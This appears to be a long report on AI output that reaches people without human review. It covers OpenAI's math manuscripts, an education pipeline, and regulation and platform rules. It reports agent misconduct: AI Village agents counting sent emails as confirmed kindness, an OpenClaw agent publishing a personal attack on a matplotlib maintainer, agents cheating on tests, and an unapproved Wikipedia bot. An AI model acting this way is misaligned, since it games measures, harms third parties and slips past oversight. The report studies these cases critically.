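Mathematics has a stronger automated check than either coding team could use. On 6 October 2026, OpenAI published 722 mathematical manuscripts written by an unreleased model. They form 372 families of related results and came from an evaluation that posed roughly 4,000 problems, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Publishes 722 AI-Generated Math Manuscripts From An Unreleased Model*. The average result used about as much computing as three hours of thinking by ChatGPT Pro. At 40 hours per manuscript, refereeing the whole collection would take one specialist about 15 years of full-time work.

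Many of the proofs, but not all, come with a version in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check mathematics. This version gives the theorem as a precise formal statement and the proof as a series of steps in code. A small core program accepts the proof only if every step follows, by fixed rules, from the axioms, definitions and results it has already accepted, so it rejects a false step even if the step looks persuasive. The program applies the same rules to the first manuscript and the seven-hundredth, while a tired reviewer may become less strict.

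A successful check establishes that the formal statement follows from its assumptions, but not that it means the same as the claim in the manuscript. For example, Lean's natural numbers start at 0, and subtracting 5 from 3 gives 0. Someone who overlooks this can prove a statement that looks like the intended theorem but isn't. Contradictory assumptions cause a worse problem. A theorem about whole numbers that are both even and odd will pass whatever it concludes, because there are no such numbers.

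A person therefore still has to read the formal statement and its definitions, but usually not the proof. This can save a lot of reading when the statement is short and the proof is long. The readable manuscript may also contain errors that its Lean version does not.

Lean can't check whether a result is new or important either. Scientific American reported that an earlier result from OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra was less novel than it had seemed. Its key step combined ideas from papers published in 2016 and 2019. Andreas Thom, a co-author of the 2019 paper, called it "creative and at the same time elementary". The result would have passed a proof check whether or not anyone credited those papers.

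Manuscripts without a Lean proof are much closer to ordinary unread output. OpenAI acknowledges that some of them could contain errors and promises to publish corrections as new versions while keeping the old ones public. Such errors are hard to spot. In February, an internal OpenAI model attempted the ten research-level problems of a challenge called First Proof, and the company warned in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that correctness was hard to establish without expert review. After experts had commented, OpenAI thought at least five of the ten proofs were probably correct, but one it had been confident about turned out to be wrong, as Digital Watch's *OpenAI model revises proof claim* reported. The October model is newer and probably better, so that success rate may no longer apply.

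Formal checking seems to have fallen behind the writing of manuscripts. On 1 August, OpenAI published ten results, each with a Lean proof, according to noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate*. The October release has 72 times as many manuscripts, and formal proofs cover only part of it. OpenAI says in *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* that it will add more formal proofs as it obtains them.

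Outside checking had barely begun when the manuscripts came out, and the Free Press Journal noted that nobody had independently verified the claims. The Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence, a panel of mathematicians that OpenAI had consulted, had not endorsed them, according to International Business Times Australia's *OpenAI Releases 722 AI-Written Math Papers Claiming Hundreds of Breakthroughs*. Anyone can rerun the Lean proofs without trusting OpenAI, but experts may need months or years to confirm major results that lack Lean proofs.

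OpenAI also chose which results were significant enough to publish. Business Standard's *OpenAI shares summaries of math problems solved by its unreleased model* reported that the advisory group had urged AI companies to disclose the model, prompts and computing behind such work. OpenAI published estimates of the computing, but not the prompts or the model's name. Outsiders therefore can't repeat the evaluation to measure how often the model produces a convincing but wrong proof.

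### Two human gates in an education pipeline

Prose guides have no automatic checker like Lean, and one team that publishes them has a person approve each one. *An AI Factory for Technology Education* (Hernandez, Amado-Salvatierra and Hernandez Rizzardini, 2026) describes a system that published 26 guides to AI software between March and July 2026. After an operator chooses a topic, an agent researches it and writes an outline, which the operator approves or sends back. The agent then writes the guide, along with social media posts and message templates, and the operator approves or returns the whole package. The system publishes nothing without both approvals.

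The first gate can catch a badly chosen angle, a missing section or the wrong kind of guide before the agent writes any pages. The second is the only chance to catch a false statement in the finished text. Between the two, the agent may ask the operator at most one set of questions.

Automated checks run before each gate. Before choosing topics, software scans video channels and forums, and it stops with an error if the scan returns too little. The team added this rule after a failed scan produced a briefing that looked authoritative but missed an important topic. The agent may use videos to learn what readers want, but it must support factual claims from official documentation. While writing, it imitates approved examples, follows the sourcing rules, removes 24 known faults of machine-written prose, and completes a checklist for each item. The agent that wrote a guide also decides whether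 it passes, because no separate model reviews the work.

The operator reports spending about 30 minutes on each of three guides a week, including both gates, publication and scheduling. A typical guide has a main page and six further pages, and comes with up to 15 posts and ten message templates. Nobody could check every claim in 30 minutes. In a later version of the system, running on Claude Sonnet 5.5, the operator's time fell to about ten minutes a guide, excluding distribution.

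Hernandez and colleagues don't say how many outlines or finished guides the operator sent back, and they didn't measure factual errors. The positions of the gates therefore show what an operator could catch, but not what this operator caught. The agent keeps notes on faults that people repeatedly correct and uses those notes in later guides, which is some indirect evidence that people found problems at the second gate.

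Parts of the system run without a person approving each output. It sent 2,803 direct messages automatically from human-approved templates. Twice a week, another process analyses how readers responded to posts and rewrites the rules for future ones, though the operator can overrule it afterwards. The analysis gives most weight to comments, which readers had to leave to receive a guide. It doesn't measure accuracy, so a popular guide full of mistakes would count as a success.

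### What builders leave out

| Pipeline | What people read | Main automated check | What the check can miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's coding team | Changes, if they choose to | Agent reviewers, linters and trial runs | Slow decline that no rule covers |
| StrongDM | No code | Hidden scenarios, judged by a model | Situations that no scenario covers |
| OpenAI's mathematics | Not stated for most manuscripts | Lean, for many of the proofs | A formal statement that differs from the claim |
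| Education guides | The outline and the finished package | The agent's own checklists | False claims that the agent believes |

None of these four accounts reports how many errors reached users or readers. The developers also had reasons to present their work well. OpenAI sells Codex, and StrongDM is promoting its method to other companies. A team whose unread code failed would have little to gain from announcing it, so the published cases probably overstate how often the approach works.

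The builders' admissions of problems are more credible than their reports of success, because they gained nothing by inventing problems. Agents cheated on tests at StrongDM, poor code accumulated at OpenAI, and OpenAI was confident in a wrong proof. Each of these problems was found because somebody looked, so even completely honest builders would leave out similar problems that nobody noticed.

Of these sources, only Anthropic's study has a comparison group, because people and auto mode judged the same commands. The two coding pipelines changed the writer, the checks and the amount of human reading all at once, so their results can't be attributed to any one of these changes. In the company records covered in the section on code repositories, the share of changes without human review nearly tripled, and reversals didn't rise as a share of all changes. Given those records and the OpenAI account,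 a sudden collapse after review ends seems unlikely for well-tested software, but five months is too short to rule out slower damage.

### Which checks could replace a reader

An automated check can replace a reader if it detects the faults that would have made the reader stop the output and tests against something the writing model can't alter. Lean meets both conditions for the steps of a proof. A test that the agent can rewrite fails the second condition, as StrongDM discovered. A checklist that the agent fills in about its own guide meets neither condition well.

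By this standard, software is a better candidate than most writing. Pan and colleagues found that coding agents were a rare case in which builders got quick, automatic feedback, because they could compile the code and run tests. An insurer's agent might make mistakes that go unnoticed until a patient's approval is late or the company loses money. The log summary falls in between. Ordinary code can check the count and, given a calendar of planned restarts, could also remove the four false alarms, but no program can check the summary against what only the engineer knows.

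With strong checks in place, people can often read something shorter than the full output. Mathematicians can read a formal statement instead of a long proof, and a software team can read its scenarios instead of the code. *Harness Engineering*, a commentary on Lopopolo's account, similarly recommends directing human effort to where it matters most, not necessarily eliminating it. People rejected 39% of Claude Code's plans, which suggests that they do engage with short documents of this kind.

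This works only if something reliable connects the short text to the long one. Lean guarantees that the proof supports the formal statement, and good tests give partial assurance that code does what its scenarios require. An approved outline gives much less assurance, because the guide can follow it section by section and still give the wrong price for a subscription. The operator has about half an hour to notice such an error.

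## Cases in which unreviewed output reached people

Developers seldom publicise faults in output they haven't read, but recipients sometimes do. Recipients have described emails, a personal attack and false news alerts that apparently went out without anyone reading them first. In two of these cases, the recipients or the operators also published enough of the agent's instructions to show how the output came about.

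### Acts of kindness from the AI Village

The non-profit Sage began its AI Village experiment in April 2025 with four agents that shared a group chat and tried to raise money for charity. Hawking reports in *Legendary Dev Loses His Mind Over AI Agent’s Unsolicited ‘Act of Kindness’* that they had raised $1,984 by late September. By December there were ten agents, each with its own email account.

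On 22 December, the organisers asked the agents for "as many (and as wonderful!)" acts of kindness as they could manage by the end of the week. An act would count only if the recipient confirmed that they appreciated it. AI Digest's record of what followed, *Do random acts of kindness!* (2025), includes a narrative by Claude Sonnet 4.5, with a warning that the narrative may be inaccurate.

On the first day, Claude Opus 4.5 thanked 11 software developers by email and Claude Haiku 4.5 sent 24 emails. The agents checked only that each message had gone out, by looking for Gmail's "Message sent" notice and then for the message in the Sent folder. They counted 118 acts by Christmas Eve and 157 by Christmas Day, mostly emails. AI Digest records one confirmed warm reply, from Laurie Blake of Caning Canada, a chair-caning business.

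This fits Goodhart's law only loosely, because the organisers had chosen a sensible measure, and by that measure the agents had scored 1, not 157. The agents counted sent emails instead, perhaps because they could confirm those without waiting for anyone. A short program could have applied the organisers' rule by pausing the emails after, say, 30 had gone out without a confirmation. It would probably have paused them on the first day, although people may also have been slow to reply because of the holiday.

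The best-known email went to Rob Pike, who helped create the Go programming language and the UTF-8 text encoding. Willison (2025), in *How Rob Pike got spammed with an AI slop “act of kindness”*, reconstructed the episode from the project's logs. On Christmas Day, Opus found Pike's email address by adding ".patch" to the GitHub URL of one of his code changes, which shows the author's email, and wrote to him six minutes later. In the previous half hour it had also emailed Anders Hejlsberg and Guido van Rossum, two other creators of programming languages. Pike published the email with a furious reply.

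The AI-written narrative seems to date the complaints too early. According to the narrative, Opus found objections from van Rossum and another developer, Dan Abramov, at 18:10 on Christmas Day. But the logs show that Opus emailed van Rossum at 18:28 and Pike at 18:43, apparently in the same time zone. Unless another agent had already written to van Rossum, he would have been objecting to an email he hadn't received. The narrative also quotes a message saying that the complaints justified a new policy against such emails, which the organisers introduced on 26 December, so the agents probably found the complaints that day. The order matters because, in the narrative's version, Opus kept emailing strangers after a recipient had asked it to stop.

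The email to Pike thanked him for things he had done, so it would have passed a fact-check, but he didn't want it. Willison makes the same point about an earlier episode, when the project's Claude agents sent about 300 emails to charities and games journalists over two weeks. Most contained factual errors, though the agents had also invented most of the addresses. Willison thinks the errors were to be expected and the real problem was sending strangers unsolicited email that nobody had reviewed.

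Reading all 157 messages at a minute each would have taken the organisers less than three hours, though it's less certain that they would have stopped the emails. Adam Binksmith, a co-creator of the project, told Willison that recipients had reacted more negatively than the team would have predicted. An organiser who expected people to be pleased might have approved the first few emails and then stopped checking. A reviewer who doesn't share the recipients' view of a message can approve the very things they object to.

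Binksmith defended the experiment by arguing that researchers need to give agents email accounts to learn how well they handle real tasks, such as running a shop or organising an event. He added that the agents hadn't emailed many people until recently. Hawking reports that he also expected the emails to waste very little time, and that he called watching agents pursue open-ended goals "generally valuable and important". He's probably right about the time, since at a minute each the recipients would have spent under three hours in total. But none of them had agreed to take part, and the reading time doesn't reflect how angry Pike was. Binksmith conceded that the team should probably have changed the agents' instructions after the earlier emails to charities.

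On 26 December, the organisers told the agents not to email anyone who hadn't contacted them first. The agents began preparing contributions to open-source projects instead, and the organisers had to forbid unsolicited activity on GitHub as well. Neither limit was technically enforced. Willison thought it would be better to disable the email accounts, then realised that an agent with full use of a computer could sign up for a new one.

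### The attack on a matplotlib maintainer

In February 2026, Scott Shambaugh, a maintainer of the Python charting library matplotlib, rejected a pull request from MJ Rathbun, an account belonging to an OpenClaw agent. The agent's blog then carried a post of about 1,100 words attacking him personally, and the agent linked to it from the pull request. An apology followed on the same blog. The code, the attack and the apology all appeared within 59 hours of continuous activity.

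Several days later, the operator came forward anonymously and described the project as a social experiment to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software, in a statement reproduced in The Shamblog's *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me*. The operator ran the agent on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and switched between models from several companies so that no single company could see everything the agent did.

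He had told the agent to create scheduled tasks for almost everything and to manage them itself. These tasks made it check for mentions on GitHub, look for projects, write fixes, open pull requests and answer comments. He also told it to blog often, so that he could read about its work there instead of receiving messages. He therefore monitored the agent through a public blog, where he could see a post only when everyone else could.

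The agent gave him chances to step in. When it reported a comment on a pull request, he usually answered with something like "you respond, dont ask me". He says he did not order the attack or read it before the agent published it. When the agent told him about the angry response, he replied only that it should act more professionally.

A file called SOUL.md defined the agent's personality. It described the agent as a "scientific programming God" with strong opinions, who should not back down when right and should champion free speech. The "only real rule" was not to be an asshole or leak private information. The Shamblog stresses how mild these instructions were. The file contained none of the elaborate tricks people use to get around a model's safety training, and it did not call for an attack on anyone.

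It isn't clear who wrote each line of the file. OpenClaw's default version includes an invitation for the agent to edit it, and the operator didn't know when the lines about standing firm and free speech had appeared. Misspellings such as "1st ammendment" suggest that a person wrote some lines, but others read like a model's writing. Shambaugh suspects that the operator wrote some of the lines and the agent changed or added others.

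He also published odds on three explanations of the attack.

| Explanation | Odds | Evidence that Shambaugh gives |
|---|---|---|
| The agent wrote and posted it without direction or review | 75% | Research and long posts too fast for a person; AI-like style and invented facts; matching copies of SOUL.md; an apology and no further attacks |
| The operator ordered it, or saw it and approved | 20% | An anonymous operator whose account nobody can verify; the ability to message the agent throughout; six days of silence; possible motives such as attention or trolling |
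| A person wrote it, or prompted it in a chat, and posed as an agent | 5% | No earlier attack of this kind; a study suggesting that people often posed as agents on Moltbook |

The evidence against the last explanation is stronger than the evidence for choosing between the other two. Fast research and AI-like prose suggest that software wrote the post, but an agent would write just as quickly if its operator had typed "attack him". Shambaugh has no logs of the messages between the operator and the agent, so to distinguish an unprompted attack from an ordered one, he has to rely mainly on their statements and on the absence of later attacks. The Moltbook study he cites appears to be Li's. Its figure of about 54% describes agents that posted at uneven intervals, so it gives little support to the 5% either.

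The exact explanation matters a great deal for judging what review does, because if the operator saw and approved the post, the case isn't an example of unreviewed output. Shambaugh, however, argues that it doesn't matter much, because either way personal attacks are now easy to produce and hard to trace.

If the operator's account is true, he could have read the post in about five minutes and seen, without any programming knowledge, that it attacked a named volunteer. But he might not have stopped it, since he left the post online after the apology and kept the agent running for six days after the attack. Other readers also gave Shambaugh limited protection, as about a quarter of those who commented on the dispute sided with the agent, according to The Decoder. The account went inactive on GitHub after Shambaugh asked the operator to shut the agent down.

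### Two emails to a security expert

On 2 September 2026, the security writer Bruce Schneier published two emails under the title *AI Agents Are Now Emailing Me with Their Security Concerns*. He called them "vaguely coherent". Both senders described themselves as autonomous agents and mentioned the same website, agentatwork.xyz, so the emails probably came from one project.

The sender of the first email, "Tenner", claimed to be a Claude agent that had been given a server, $4.75 and 24 hours to turn the money into $10. It said it had to disclose that it was an AI if anyone sincerely asked. It reported that in 20 hours no service had rejected it through an identity check, because other barriers came first. Most sites had kept it out through tests to tell people from bots, distrust of data-centre addresses and minimum account ages, but six of the seven emails it sent from its home-made mail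 server were accepted.

The second email described a survey of sign-up forms on Lemmy, a network of discussion sites. Of 257 sites that required an application, eight included an instruction meant to trip up bots. One hid it in characters that people can't see. The sender withheld that site's name because publishing it would defeat the trap.

A person could have checked some of these claims before the emails went out, but it's hard to identify a fault that a check would have caught. Neither message asked for money, both admitted limitations, and at least one person who commented on Schneier's post found the first one useful. The emails took a few minutes of Schneier's time. An unrequested message can be worth reading, and any rule against agent email would have to take that into account.

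The emails are also weak evidence of autonomy. When a commenter suggested that a person might be pretending to be an AI, Schneier answered "Possibly" and added that both emails read like AI writing. As in the matplotlib case, the style shows at most that a model wrote the text, and a person could still have chosen to send it.

### Thousands of agents looking for work on iLands

Unwanted email is harder to ignore when many agents choose the same recipients, as happened with iLands, a platform that opened to the public on 27 July 2026. Its users create AI characters with a name, a purpose and a memory, and the platform can give each one an email address. The site displayed more than 81,000 active agents on 25 September, according to Mint's *AI bots are flooding researchers with requests for data, money and collaboration* (2026).

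An iLands agent uses tokens as it runs and goes dormant when they run out. Its owner can buy more, and owners buy about 80% of tokens, according to Inc. Russia. Agents can also earn tokens by selling services, and many of them email strangers to offer those services for this reason.

In Tedium's *The Worst Spam Emails* (2026), the journalist Ernie Smith recounts receiving more than a dozen emails from AI agents in three days, most offering research for around $25. The first corrected a myth on his website about the origin of the "404" error. The correction seems to have been right, but it still annoyed Smith, a freelancer whose job the agents were offering to do.

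Koebler (2026), in *AI Agent Platform Reinvents Spam, Floods Inboxes Worldwide*, lists some of the stranger offers sent to the news site 404 Media. One agent proposed to watch public surveillance cameras and describe what happened. Another had found small mistakes in out-of-print maps. Three more emails arrived in the few hours it took to write the article. According to the Italian site TecnoAndroid, administrators on Mastodon, a social network of independently run servers, also received messages. The site quotes one from Ren, an agent that wrote "intimate" pieces about real places. Many Mastodon administrators are volunteers without a large company's filters or moderators.

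AI agents emailed academics who write about AI especially often. Jeff Sebo, a philosopher at New York University who studies AI consciousness, told Koebler that he had received about 40 emails in a week, nearly all of which began by mentioning his research. He later told *Nature* that he had received more than 50 in one week. Most asked for donations or paid work. An agent offered the computer scientist Toby Walsh a portrait for $20 and said the payment would help it survive. Adrian Barnett, a statistician, got a request for sensitive data on possibly fraudulent research papers. He refused because he didn't know where the data would end up.

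Many of the emails would have looked reasonable to an owner who read them one at a time. *I Posted on Hacker News. Two AI Agents Emailed Me*, by the founder of a small database company who writes as JayJay, reproduces one from an iLands agent called Razzlo. The agent had found his comment on a discussion site, understood his product, named its competitors and offered a research report for $20. It stated that it was an AI and promised not to send follow-ups. JayJay found no fault with its choice of recipient, but he objected that personal research used to take the sender several minutes per email, which limited how many anyone could send, and that this limit is gone.

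Reviewing each output would therefore have done little to help Sebo. Suppose 81,000 agents each email one person a month, all chosen from the same 2,000 journalists and academics. Each of those people would receive about 40 emails a month, but an owner who read and approved a polite question about AI consciousness would see only that one email and not know about the others. Only the platform or the recipient could see the pattern.

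The platform's founder, Kaixin Tang, apologised to Sebo and said that a review had found no platform directive or human orchestration behind the emails. That may be true, but the platform had built a system in which agents stop running unless somebody pays, so it didn't need to order any of them to write to a philosopher who cares about AI welfare. Owners also had some part in it, since agents can email people only if the necessary permissions are switched on, according to *When the Senders Are Machines* (Kgomo, 2026). None of these accounts establishes how many owners read their agents' emails before they were sent.

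After the complaints, iLands added a link that lets recipients unsubscribe from a single email or from all email sent through the platform. Koebler confirmed that the link exists. It should help recipients who use it, but it can't prevent the first unwanted email. Tang said the company was also considering limits on how fast agents can send email and checks for several agents contacting the same person. These measures would address the fault more directly because they would limit repeated emails before they are sent.

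Sebo decided not to reply to any of the emails, partly because there were so many. A sincere question from an agent's owner would have gone unanswered, just like the requests for money. iLands co-founder Lijin Chen knew of no collaboration between an agent and a researcher that had started this way, so the senders don't seem to have gained much.

### False alerts about earthquakes and news

Emails from agents looking for work are unwelcome even when they're accurate. People mostly want alerts, and the harm comes from false ones. In two older cases, software turned incoming information into alerts.

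In June 2017, the *Los Angeles Times* reported as new a magnitude 6.8 earthquake that had happened near Santa Barbara in 1925. The US Geological Survey had been correcting the earthquake's location in its historical records, and its system sent the correction out as a new alert. Quakebot, the newspaper's program for writing short reports from these alerts, produced a story from it. The newspaper soon deleted what it called an automated tweet and told readers that the earthquake was 92 years old.

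The word "automated" suggests that nobody read the tweet before it appeared, but it doesn't show whether an editor had approved the story. Approval would not have guaranteed a correct report, as the newspaper's three approved reports of imaginary earthquakes show. An editor in Los Angeles might have wondered why nobody nearby had felt such a strong earthquake. Software could have caught the error even more easily, because the faulty alert was dated 2025, eight years in the future. One line of code rejecting future dates would have stopped the story without delaying genuine warnings.

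In late 2024, Apple's iPhones began using a language model to condense several notifications into one short summary. In December, the BBC complained about a summary of its notifications that falsely said Luigi Mangione, the man accused of murdering the chief executive of the insurer UnitedHealthcare, had shot himself. The next month, another summary reported that Luke Littler had won the world darts championship, though he had not yet played the final. Apple suspended summaries for news apps in January 2025, about a month after the BBC's complaint.

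BBC journalists had written and checked the original headlines. Apple's software introduced the errors afterwards, on readers' phones, where no editor at either company could see them. An editor could have spotted either error in seconds, but reviewing every summary would have meant reading millions of people's notifications, an intolerable invasion of privacy. Apple could instead have tested the model on a large set of past headlines or excluded news from the start. The model was small enough to run on a phone in 2024, so its error rate is weak evidence about current models. The errors also harmed the BBC because the false claims appeared under its name.

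An automated check was possible in the earthquake case because the error broke a simple rule. No such rule distinguishes "Mangione shot himself" from a true headline about him. A program would have to compare the summary with the original notifications, a language task like the one the model had just got wrong.

### How long the faults lasted

| Case | How long the problem continued | Who bore most of the cost | What stopped or reduced it |
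|---|---|---|---|
| AI Village | Four days in December, after about 300 emails in the autumn | Developers and other strangers | New instructions, after public anger |
| matplotlib | The agent ran for six days after the attack | One maintainer | The account went inactive after the operator came forward |
| Emails to Schneier | Two known emails | One writer, slightly | Nothing known |
| iLands | At least two weeks, from late August | Journalists, academics and administrators | An unsubscribe link, after complaints |
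| Earthquake report | Briefly | Readers, and the newspaper's reputation | The newspaper deleted its tweet |
| Apple's summaries | About a month after the BBC complained | Readers and news publishers | Apple suspended news summaries |

Operators who acted usually did so after someone outside had complained or published the output. The earthquake report was corrected fastest because anyone in the area could tell that there had been no earthquake, and the newspaper had a reputation to protect. The matplotlib operator could have acted just as quickly but was anonymous and lost little by waiting. This fits the theory that operators do too little review when others bear the losses, though six cases are too few to establish it.

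The complaints also tended to come from people or organisations with an audience. Pike had a large following, Schneier and Smith have well-read blogs, and Apple was responding to the BBC. An iLands email to someone without an audience would probably not have led to an apology or an unsubscribe link.

### Why the cases don't give a rate

These cases can't show how common harmful unread output is, because people write about an agent's email when it's strange, infuriating or addressed to somebody famous, and not about a server alert that correctly reported a full disk. More reports don't solve this problem. Entrepreneur's *Researchers Studying AI Consciousness Are Getting Strange Emails* describes similar emails to the researchers Cameron Berg, Henry Shevlin and Toby Ord, and Berg said he had received "quite a few". But the article doesn't give the number of agents writing to people, or the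 number of others they wrote to.

Calculating how often messages cause trouble requires a count of all messages sent. For iLands, the public figures include the number of active agents but not the number of emails. The 40 emails that reached Sebo in a week would be one in 2,500 if its agents had sent 100,000, or one in 25 if they had sent 1,000. The company could settle this by publishing how many emails its agents sent, how many people received them and how many unsubscribed.

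The AI Village comes closest to a full count because it publishes its logs. At least three recipients of the 157 claimed acts objected (Pike, van Rossum and Abramov), and one sent warm thanks. The known complaint rate is therefore about 2%, but it comes from a single experiment run over one Christmas with models from 2025. Most of the other recipients didn't answer. They may have been pleased or annoyed, or may never have opened the email.

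## What laws, platforms and model specifications require

Most of the operators in the previous section acted only after somebody complained. Written rules can require a person to make a decision earlier. Some require an operator to get approval before an agent starts work, some expect a person to read each output, and some let agents publish without prior checks and penalise the operator afterwards. These rules are much better evidence of what an institution wants than of what operators do.

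### Article 50(4) of the EU AI Act

Article 50(4) of the European Union's AI Act requires deployers, the people or organisations using an AI system, to disclose when AI has generated or altered text published to inform the public on matters of public interest. According to the wording in Eduverse's *Transparency obligations for certain AI systems*, this duty does not apply if the text has gone through human review or editorial control and a person or company holds editorial responsibility for it. Uses that the law authorises for fighting crime are also exempt.

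The article therefore doesn't force anyone to read AI text before publishing it. A newspaper that uses an agent to summarise each town council decision must either have an editor check every summary or publish them with a label. The maximum fine for breaking the rule is €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, it is whichever is lower.

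The labelling duty took effect on 2 August 2026. The EU amended the Act that summer, but according to the European Commission's *Transparency obligations under Article 50 of the AI Act*, the only delay within Article 50 is for makers of generative systems that were already on the market, who have until 2 December to add machine-readable marks to their output. Publishers of unread articles got no extra time, and must label even text that an agent wrote before 2 August if it is published after that date.

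The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) interpret the rule's scope, though only the EU's Court of Justice can give a binding interpretation. A text counts as published if a fairly large, open-ended group of unrelated people can read it, even behind a paywall. A weather institute's storm warning on social media would count, as would a listed company's reports to investors. Messages inside an organisation don't count, so the engineer's log agent can post to her team's channel without a label. Private correspondence doesn't count either, which probably excludes most of the agents' emails to strangers described in the previous section.

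People who use AI for personal, non-professional purposes are also exempt from labelling. A hobbyist's agent could publish unlabelled political commentary every half hour without a human reading it first, unless the hobbyist regularly earned money from it.

### What the Commission counts as review

The Commission defines human review as a deliberate examination of the substance of a text by someone with relevant knowledge and professional judgement. The reviewer must at least check the facts. A spelling check, a quick approval, an editorial policy that exists only on paper and automated review don't qualify. One of its examples of inadequate review is a site where one AI system writes the articles, another edits them, and a person corrects the grammar.

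This standard is much stricter than most of the review described earlier. An agency that had a language model write 3,700 earnings stories a quarter would need about 617 hours to review each one for ten minutes. If it relied on spot checks, only the checked stories would seem to qualify for the exception, because the review has to cover the text itself. The agency would probably label the rest.

A publisher also loses the exception to labelling if an AI system makes a substantive change to an article after an editor has approved it. A page that an agent updates on a schedule would therefore need a label after the first substantive change that nobody reviewed, even if someone had carefully checked the original.

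The EU also has a voluntary code of practice, *CoP Transparency of AI generated content* (2026), which publishers can follow to show that they comply. Media companies can rely on their existing editorial procedures. Other signatories need a written policy, a named person or organisation with editorial responsibility, and an overview of their review staff and procedures. They don't have to document each review.

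That exemption reduces paperwork, but an authority may then have no record of whether anyone read a particular article. It could still compare a site's staff with the number of articles it publishes. If a site publishes 1,440 articles a month and lists one part-time reviewer, that person can't be checking the facts in all of them. The duty had applied for only two months by early October 2026, so it's too soon to know whether it makes publishers read more of their articles or just add labels.

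Under another EU law, the European Media Freedom Act, media companies can get special protection when a very large online platform wants to suspend or restrict their content. To qualify, according to Taylor Wessing's *The DSA, the EMFA and the AI content conundrum*, they have to declare that they don't provide AI-generated content without human review or editorial control, so labelling the content is not enough.

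### Agents that contact people

Emails that an agent sends without human review are more likely to fall under Article 50(1), which requires makers of AI systems to design them so that people know they are dealing with AI. The European Commission interprets this as covering agents that manage correspondence, make bookings or negotiate contracts. Such an agent should disclose that it is an AI and on whose behalf it is acting, no later than its first contact with someone. An email could carry an AI label at the top. A maker that can't predict whether its agent will interact with people has to design it to make the disclosure whenever contact is reasonably likely.

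"Tenner", the agent that emailed Bruce Schneier, said it had to disclose that it was an AI if anyone sincerely asked. The Commission's standard would require disclosure even if nobody asked. But recipients may still object to a labelled email, as JayJay did to a clearly labelled sales message. Naming the person behind the agent could help more, because the recipient would know whom to ask to stop it.

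The Commission doesn't consider an agent to be interacting directly with the recipient if a person properly reviews the AI's text and sends it as the main correspondent. An operator can't avoid disclosure merely by having the option to intervene.

### Wikipedia's approval of bots and ban on AI text

English Wikipedia requires bots to have approval before they start work. A Bot Approvals Group grants it after considering technical quality. Bots must also be harmless and useful, and use separate accounts. The bot policy covers fully automatic programs as well as tools that help people edit.

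Prior approval suits a template program like Lsjbot better than a language model, whose articles are harder to predict.

In early 2026, Wikipedia editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running as an unapproved bot. In a blog post quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the 'I'm Being Censored' Playbook After Getting Banned*, the agent accepted that the block was fair because nobody had applied for approval. According to the blog, someone had told the agent to edit Wikipedia, but it chose the articles and made the changes without human approval. It had been editing for weeks before anyone flagged it. The agent also filed a conduct complaint against human editors, according to The Wikipedian's *TomWikiAssist*, so enforcing the rule created more work for volunteers.

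The agent itself claimed in the blog that the edits were accurate and had citations, but the block didn't depend on whether that was true. Because bots need approval in advance, editors can block an unapproved bot without proving that its edits are bad, though they still have to notice it.

On 20 March 2026, Wikipedia's volunteers also banned the use of language models to generate or rewrite article content, with exceptions for translation and basic copyedits. The earlier rule had banned only the use of AI to write new articles from scratch, according to Adair (2026), in *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content*. Editors can accept suggested copyedits to their own writing only after human review, and the model must not add content of its own, according to Boing Boing's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content* (2026).

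Wikipedia thus goes further than the EU. An editor who has a model write an article and then checks every fact would satisfy the Commission's test for review but still break Wikipedia's rule. The reason may be the work that AI text creates for other editors. 404 Media's *Wikipedia Bans AI-Generated Content* quotes a complaint that reports about language models were overwhelming them. With a ban, editors don't have to argue over how carefully somebody checked a text, though they still have to work out whether a model wrote it. A drop in such reports would be the most direct sign that the ban works, but it could also mean that AI text had become harder to recognise.

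### Search rankings and code projects

Since March 2024, Google's spam policies have prohibited "scaled content abuse", which means producing many pages mainly to manipulate search rankings and not to help users. The rule applies whether people or software wrote the pages, so a site can publish unread AI articles without breaking it if the articles are useful. Google penalizes violations after publication by lowering the site's rank or removing it from results.

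In April 2024, Google said that its changes had reduced low-quality, unoriginal content in search results by 45%. This is one of the few measured effects of any rule discussed here, but it's Google's own figure. Google changed its ranking systems at the same time, so the figure doesn't isolate the effect of the policy. It also measures what people saw in search results, not how much text publishers produced without reading it.

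Some open-source projects require a person to read each submission. LLVM, which makes widely used tools for building software, adopted a policy in early 2026 that lets contributors use AI but requires them to read and review the output before asking anyone else to. The policy also bans agents that act in the project's spaces without human approval. The review requirement makes the contributor, who benefits from the submission, read it before the maintainers do. But maintainers can't see whether she read it, so they may have to judge by whether she can answer questions about it.

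GitHub leaves such decisions to each project. In February 2026, it added settings that let owners turn off pull requests or accept them only from approved collaborators. Software can enforce these settings without anyone judging whether a contribution came from AI. They also shut out human newcomers, including people who would have fixed a bug without AI.

| Rule | Where the human decision falls | Can an agent publish unread? |
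|---|---|---|
| AI Act, Article 50(4) | At each output, or not at all | Yes, with a label |
| Media Freedom Act protection | At each output | Yes, but the publisher loses the special protection |
| Wikipedia's bot policy | Before the task | Yes, once the task has approval |
| Wikipedia's rule on AI text | At each suggested copyedit | No |
| Google's spam policy | After publication | Yes, if the pages are meant to help users |
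| LLVM's AI policy | At each output | No |

### What developers ask of an unwatched model

A developer can also try to train the model to behave well when nobody is watching. Under Anthropic's constitution, which sets out how its Claude models should behave, Claude should do careful work even if no one will check it. In the January 2026 version, Claude should also stay within the scope people have authorised, avoid harming or deceiving third parties on behalf of its users, and behave the same way whether or not anyone is observing. It should be honest about what it did, what it didn't do and how confident it is.

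The constitution treats pausing as a trade-off. Waiting for an answer can waste a lot of time on a long task, so Claude should look for ways to ask a question while continuing to work, or make choices that people can easily see and undo. But it should be most willing to stop just before a potentially destructive action. This advice is hard to apply to publishing, because an operator can delete a post but can't undo its effect on people who have already read it.

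OpenAI's equivalent document is the Model Spec. In its September 2025 version, an agent should work within a scope agreed with the user, which covers the goals it may pursue, the side effects it may cause and when it should stop to ask. It should keep side effects small, prefer reversible steps and report what it changed. Every scope also needs a time limit or similar constraint, so that the agent stops unless somebody renews its permission. ChatGPT's automatic finance updates, which continue until a user pauses or deletes them, seem hard to reconcile with that requirement unless the limit applies separately to each run.

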